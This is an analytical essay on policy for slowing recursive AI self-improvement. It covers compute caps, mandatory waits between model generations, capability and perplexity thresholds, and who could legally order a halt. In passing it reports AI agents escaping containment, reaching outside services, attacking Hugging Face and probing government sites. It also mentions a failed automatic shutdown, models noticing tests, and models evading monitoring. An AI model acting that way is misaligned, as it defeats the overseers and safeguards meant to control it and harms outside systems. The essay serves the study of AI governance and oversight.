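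Recursive self-improvement makes the problem worse because the loop produces better algorithms, and the better it works, the faster the cap loosens. Suppose algorithms were tripling in efficiency each year and AI systems doing the research then doubled that pace. Efficiency would rise ninefold each year, and after three years the cap would allow 729 times as much work as at the start, instead of 27 times.

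Better chips can also weaken a cap, depending on the units used to set it. Running an agent requires a chip to move data quickly as well as calculate, so a count of calculations per second can miss much of the improvement. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An owner whose chips improved at the average rate could have kept calculations per second constant and still run about 1.8 times as much agent work by the end of the year.

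A cap also has an effect only if it is lower than the amount of computing power companies could otherwise get. That amount is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be about 16 times as large after three years.

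Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them for the quarter ending in July. The slower growth is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of chips would limit growth as a cap would.

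A cap on computing power could cover most of the world's supply without every country's agreement. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American law could apply to most of it, though companies might respond by building their next data centres elsewhere.

### Thresholds in law

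Existing laws mostly use computing power to decide which models need extra safeguards. They measure it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties, such as assessing risks or reporting serious incidents, but neither law forbids larger training runs.

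Such a threshold is appealing because developers can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But a fixed threshold soon covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. The largest run on its list, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the European threshold. At fivefold annual growth, training runs increase 50 times in size in less than two and a half years. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models while staying below the threshold.

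Thresholds based on training also leave out most of the computation used to run a model. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A million copies writing 50 tokens per second would use 10²⁵ operations in less than 12 days. If the model's training had stayed just below the European threshold, this additional computation would not put the model above it. The Act counts computation that developers use to generate training data, but not the computation an agent uses to plan experiments or write code.

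Running a model for longer can also substitute for training a larger one. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others showing that spending computing power on revising and searching for answers can be better than spending it on a bigger model. A developer could therefore stay below a training threshold and recover some of the lost capability by using more computing power when the model runs.

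The number of copies matters even more for an improvement loop, since many agents can do research at once. Stewart reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. Cheap models may be poor researchers, but a law based only on the size of a training run treats one copy the same as a billion.

A bill introduced in California in December 2026 is meant to close this gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it uses a training threshold only to help decide which developers to cover. It would cover developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. The bill would then limit the share of their computing power that these developers can use for that research, including training,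 experiments and running AI agents. If the bill passes, the limit will take effect on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that an AI company uses for research to make its models more capable. The paper's example company uses 64% for this research and 19% for serving customers. The plan would cap the research share at 15% and move the rest to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has published a similar plan.

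A cap set as a share of a company's total computing power allows more computing as the total grows. Going from 64% to 15% would cut the example company's research computing by about three quarters. But if its total computing power tripled each year, 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one after about 16 months, and the company would by then have better algorithms too. It would still have less computing power for research than it would without the cap. Larsen and Dean do not expect the extra year to be enough alone, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

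Percentages are also easy to misreport, since the same chips can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Outsiders can estimate how a company divides its computing, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced such estimates for five leading developers. Enforcing a cap would require more direct evidence, and the plan calls for regular disclosures checked by an independent auditor.

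### A compulsory wait between generations

A limit can also apply to time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. A company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait substantially longer.

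Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between routine help from AI, such as writing code to filter data, and what he calls "full RSI", a closed loop in which each model builds its successor. He believes AI may soon be capable of full RSI and that no company should do it.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this experiment a small first step (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

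If every generation must wait in full before it helps to build the next, there is a simple limit on how many generations fit into a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, a 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait allows four. Building each generation takes time as well, so the real number would be lower. These are the averages per year for different building times:

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
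|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A mandatory 60-day wait between generations of an AI system reduces the number built over a long period by 25% if each takes 180 days to build, and by 98% if each takes one day. The wait therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, whereas a cap on computing power has less. Better algorithms can shorten the building time but not the wait.

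The limits in the table restrict the number of generations, not how much each one improves. Four generations that each double a system's capability make it 16 times as capable, and four that each triple it make it 81 times as capable. A company that can release only four generations a year has a reason to make each generation a larger improvement, which might make each one harder to test.

### When the older model keeps working

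The table is also based on the assumption that research stops during the wait. Neither Amodei's proposal nor Anthropic's experiment requires research to stop, because people and older models can continue it.

Suppose a company must wait 60 days before using a new model that does research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. During the wait, the old model does 60 days of work, while the new one would have done the equivalent of 90. The new model can make up the missing 30 in 20 days, so the wait delays the company's research by 20 days, not 60. If the new model were ten times as fast, the delay would be 54 days. A waiting period therefore causes the most delay when each generation is much better at research than the last.

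Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how much waiting before using each new AI model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. During each wait, research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

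The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, but Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day version would provide only about a third of a year.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's modelling to look at two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026):

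| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. His results broadly agree with Gould and Bostock's but don't independently confirm them, because both rely on the same group's modelling.

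The same reasoning explains why another of Anthropic's delays may have had little effect on the pace of research. Lotz reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers could keep developing better methods during the delay and then use them in the training run.

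### Whether 14 days is worth having

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He considers six generations optimistic and also assumes that no progress takes place during the waits. If older models keep working during them, the gain will be smaller.

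By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, which is close to the year or two Amodei wanted. So Häggström's calculation is a much stronger objection to the voluntary wait than to the proposed law. He acknowledges that Amodei suggests longer waits, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt them unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do, and he wants Anthropic to stop.

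Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic leads its rivals by only a few months, a 60-day wait could also use up much of that lead. That explains why a company might refuse to wait alone, but it does not address Häggström's argument that an AI beyond human control would be a disaster whoever built it.

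Lifland is closer to Häggström on how much delay the world needs, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He still welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it lets a company practise the technique. Besides the number of days, a working procedure needs to specify details such as which models have to wait, when the waiting period starts and who checks.

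A LessWrong forum post, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and then use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period ends. The auditor could tell from the fingerprint if the developer later used a different version. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

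The rule must also prevent companies from avoiding the wait by taking small steps. Suppose a model has to wait if it is at least 10% more capable than the one before. Ten steps of 5% would make a system 63% more capable without triggering a wait. The post instead compares each version with the last model to *complete* a wait. Under that rule, the second step would trigger a wait, because two steps of 5% come to just over 10%. Companies would still need a reliable way to measure capability, and saturated tests would not provide one.

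The wait in this plan would start at ten days and might rise to 90. It would lengthen because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models, such as those that arise when many agents work together, tasks last a long time or a model remembers earlier work. A two-week test cannot show how an agent behaves in the third week of a project. Starting with a short wait lets developers find faults in the procedure before it becomes expensive.

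The plan lets a company continue training while it tests. If training the next version had to wait for the tests to finish, developers might submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would build up unused. The next training run could then produce a larger jump in capability.

A wait that applies only to a developer's internal use leaves another gap. The California bill, for example, would let a developer sell a new model during the wait but not use it to automate frontier research. A rival too small for the bill to cover could buy access on the first day and use the model for its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes waits that cover only internal use from those that also cover customers.

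The comparison slightly favours caps on research computing over waiting periods, but the recommendation is to use both if politics allows. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits. Better algorithms weaken a cap but cannot shorten a waiting period, and a cap restrains the older models that keep working while a new one waits.

Limits on computing power and limits on time both require someone to check what the chips are doing. A company could observe a waiting period for a new model on the computers its auditors monitor while using that model for research on other computers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that auditors therefore need a full account of a company's computing power even to enforce a rule that does not mention it.

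Anthropic currently sets its 14-day wait itself. It can lengthen the wait, as Amodei says it may, but it can also shorten or abandon it if a rival pulls ahead. A time limit is reliable only if those bound by it cannot change it, whether they are AI agents or companies under commercial pressure. A law with outside auditors would make the wait harder to drop, though legislators could still change the law.

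A fixed waiting period also ends whether or not the tests have found a problem, and the company may then use the model for research unless another rule prevents it. A rule could instead require the company to hold the model back until it meets a stated condition, such as passing a safety test, but the decision would then depend again on how good the test is.

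## Halting when a capability threshold is reached

A capability threshold makes the halt depend on what a system can do rather than on a date. It works like a line of code that ends a loop once a sorting program runs twice as fast. But skill at AI research can't be measured with a clock, as sorting speed can, and the company that sets the threshold usually also decides whether a model has reached it.

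### What three companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and all three frameworks cover AI that does AI research. The table gives the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025:

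| Threshold | Level of ability | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
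| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate within one year, observed or projected | Stronger security and a written case that the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and the same review |

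Only OpenAI's upper threshold directly requires a halt in development. Its time-based test would give a late warning. If research ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress before it could confirm that the speed-up had lasted. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but it depends on someone judging whether an agent is superhuman, and many of the benchmarks that might help are saturated.

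Anthropic's threshold counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The company estimated that this combined total grew about 35-fold per year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth in a single year would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but it used a later baseline and a benchmark score, so its figure doesn't directly show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

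Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially". It runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches a threshold. The company's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which suggests that the model was still below the first of the company's two levels.

At all three companies, insiders make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies.

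The companies can also change the rules. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and stays more careful than the rival. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

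California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. A developer may still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally raise a threshold it found inconvenient.

### Anthropic crosses its own line

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended version of its filing to go public that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. An earlier version had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

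A threshold based on forecasts can trigger a halt before the dangerous system exists, which is an advantage when each round of improvement may be faster than the last. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and outsiders have little evidence for checking this forecast because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment.

Crossing the threshold did not halt the company's research. Under the 2025 text, crossing it leads to tighter security and a written argument about risk. The 2026 policy relies heavily on published risk reports. Twenty days after the declaration, Amodei still rejected a pause.

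Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, so it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The passage does not mention the capability threshold, though the timing makes a connection plausible.

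Lotz reports the same main details and adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. Both accounts rely on Amodei's essay, so the evidence for the delay comes from the company itself. One commenter on the forum post argued that the delay was only part of what Anthropic was giving up, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

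### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped training twice, both times after something went wrong. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and tightened security.

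The second pause came in late September, after a model in training reached an outside service from an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. In this broader pause, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools.

According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. TechSpot reports that OpenAI first had to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail. The company also decided to start a fresh training run with better alignment rather than continue training the model involved.

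These conditions are more demanding than a fixed date, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and its past judgement is open to question. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The September incident also exposed a fault in an automatic stopping condition. TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, says the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so someone had to end the run by hand, two and a half hours later.

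Engineers often guard against this type of failure by making stopping the default. A training run could require new permission every five minutes and stop if none arrived, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a handle. A broken connection would then end the run instead of prolonging it. This protects against a faulty switch, but not against a system that can forge the permission.

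OpenAI continued its commercial work during the pause. Four days after announcing it, the company held its developer conference, where, Basu writes, it introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and it expects to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop a major training run and still be a leader two months later. They are weaker evidence that thresholds work, because an incident triggered each pause. A company that pauses only after an incident is relying on early incidents being small enough to survive.

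### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold that several companies could share. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

Suppose a model is given "The parcel took" and has to predict the next two words, which are "three days". It gives "three" a probability of ½ and then "days" a probability of ⅛. The product is 1/16, and its square root, ¼, is the model's typical probability for the right word. Perplexity is 1 divided by this figure, or 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of ½ would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

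For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the general formula is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the *loss*. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a loss of 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 to a loss of 0.69.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's published perplexity scores started at roughly 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and have since dropped below 0.8. These must be logarithms, since perplexity cannot go below 1. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Over that small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and new results in mathematics.

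In an essay quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing alignment to work less well and models to become better at noticing when they are being tested.

Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a capability limit, measured by perplexity and other indicators, and to commit to not crossing it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set another limit and milestone. He does not say where the first limit should be.

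Better algorithms would not loosen this limit on perplexity the way they loosen a cap on computing power, because perplexity measures the result regardless of how the company achieved it. A METR researcher made this point in a personal comment in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

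However, nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by observing that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A company could set the limit well below every previous model's loss and still find that the dangerous ability had appeared before training reached it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal part of a wider plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether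 people could still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it is an awkward way to compare AI with people. Language models already predict the next token far better than people do, but people are still better at some parts of research. The post also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

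### What the measure misses

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss does not register anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives Kaplan's comparison of older OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, where higher is better:

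| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Using OpenAI's own figures, Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. Loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would therefore have had almost no effect for the first three years and a large effect in the fourth.

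Companies could also manipulate the measure. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, the loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 120. One splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and scores 1.2 per token, while the other splits it into 150 and scores 0.8. If the threshold were a loss below 1.0 per token, only the second model would reach it.

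Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing the two companies' loss per token would make Anthropic's models appear much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but companies would also have to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data and agree on how to run the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text for its measurements, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its graph could be an artefact of how it made those measurements.

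Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also warns in its reply that companies could use the time at the limit to find better ways to train models.

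Kaplan suggests tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the actual danger in recursive self-improvement, but they are harder to measure, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability. Companies would have to agree what to do when only one measure was over its limit. The safest rule is to stop as soon as any limit is crossed, but then each extra measure makes a false alarm more likely.

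### Whether one company should stop alone

Any threshold that calls for a halt eventually requires a company to stop while its rivals carry on. In late 2026 this became an open dispute over "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander opposed the idea in his essay *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defended it in replies. Häggström, who also supports it, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing down helps a little, but a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop.

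A company can object that it is only one of several developers. The leading American companies are usually only months apart, and Amodei writes that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader stopped and nobody else reacted, its halt would delay progress by no more than the length of its lead. Most of the benefit would have to come from the "raise awareness" half of the plan, in which a costly halt persuades rivals and governments that the danger is real.

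Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it builds superintelligence first, 20% if a rival does, and 2% if everybody stops for long enough to do the safety work. If it stops alone and there is a probability p that the others follow, the chance of catastrophe is

2% × p + 20% × (1 − p)

If the company stops, the chance of catastrophe is below 10% only if p is above 56%. But if the company is only slightly safer than its rivals, with an 18% chance of catastrophe, stopping is worthwhile as long as p is above about 11%. If it is no safer than they are, any p above zero is enough.

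A company that believes it is much more careful than its rivals therefore has a strong reason to keep going, and every company is likely to believe this about itself. The calculation also leaves out Häggström's view that a company's duty to avoid catastrophe does not depend on its rivals. On this view, being slightly less likely than a rival to cause a disaster does not justify risking one.

Amodei argues for continuing partly because being ahead gives Anthropic influence. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. For example, when researchers join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

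Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he does not think the safety gains justify the added racing. Amodei himself says a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully.

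Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he does not say what evidence would convince the company. Anthropic has not stopped, even though METR has already judged its case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate.

Lifland takes a position between stopping for good and competing for the lead. He wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by international talks. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so neither an American company nor the US government could gain enough time by acting alone.

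OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. But Stanciuc notes that Altman and Pachocki, another OpenAI leader, have previously said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

### Stopping together

Anthropic argued for a coordinated slowdown in its June essay on AI that builds itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. All the leading companies would have to take part and be able to prove that they had slowed down. Anthropic cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

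Inspectors could count missiles, but to verify a halt in AI development they would have to find out what a company was doing with chips that also have ordinary uses, and much of the evidence they would need is missing. In September, Anthropic published some relevant measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. It said it planned to let outside evaluators verify them.

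Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, which gives his doubts some support. He also saw no great leap in the company's evidence, which was mostly about AI writing more code. Later events have weakened parts of this criticism. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some training to their own disadvantage. But neither company has accepted a verified limit alongside its rivals, which is what Anthropic proposed.

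The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the corporate signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training, have an internal team check those controls and an outside auditor assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

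The accord contains no capability threshold or duty to halt. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may be the accord's main value for a future threshold. Altman has suggested that they discuss perplexity at those meetings.

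Competition law could make a voluntary joint halt difficult. When rivals agree to produce less or to delay new products, regulators and courts may treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever its purpose. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company that halts alone, or because a law requires it, avoids this risk.

### Who could order a halt

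No US federal law expressly gives an agency the power to stop a company from training an AI model because the model is too capable. A president could try to use emergency powers, but nobody has tested whether they extend that far. Courts and regulators can act against unlawful conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. But that remedy applies only when a company has broken an existing law, and a careful company could cross a capability threshold without breaking any.

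California's SB 53 lets the state fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, but not halt their work. Such a fine would be small for a company that spends nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in three months.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict access to a general-purpose model, or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. A company can run an improvement loop for many rounds before it releases anything, and the Commission would have difficulty applying its powers to a model that an American developer used only for its own research in the United States.

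In China, rules from 2023 allow regulators to order a company to suspend a public generative AI service. They too focus on services rather than internal research, though the Chinese government has wide informal influence over its technology companies and might not need a specific power to halt that research.

Amodei's proposed legislation would add risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on speed, including the waiting period. An agency that can extend the wait indefinitely could in effect order a halt, at least to using a new model for research. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas.

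The White House, by contrast, has proposed overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). As of July, the plan was only a proposal. If Congress adopted it without adding its own limits, it could block the California bill to cap research computing and any later state law that let officials halt a training run.
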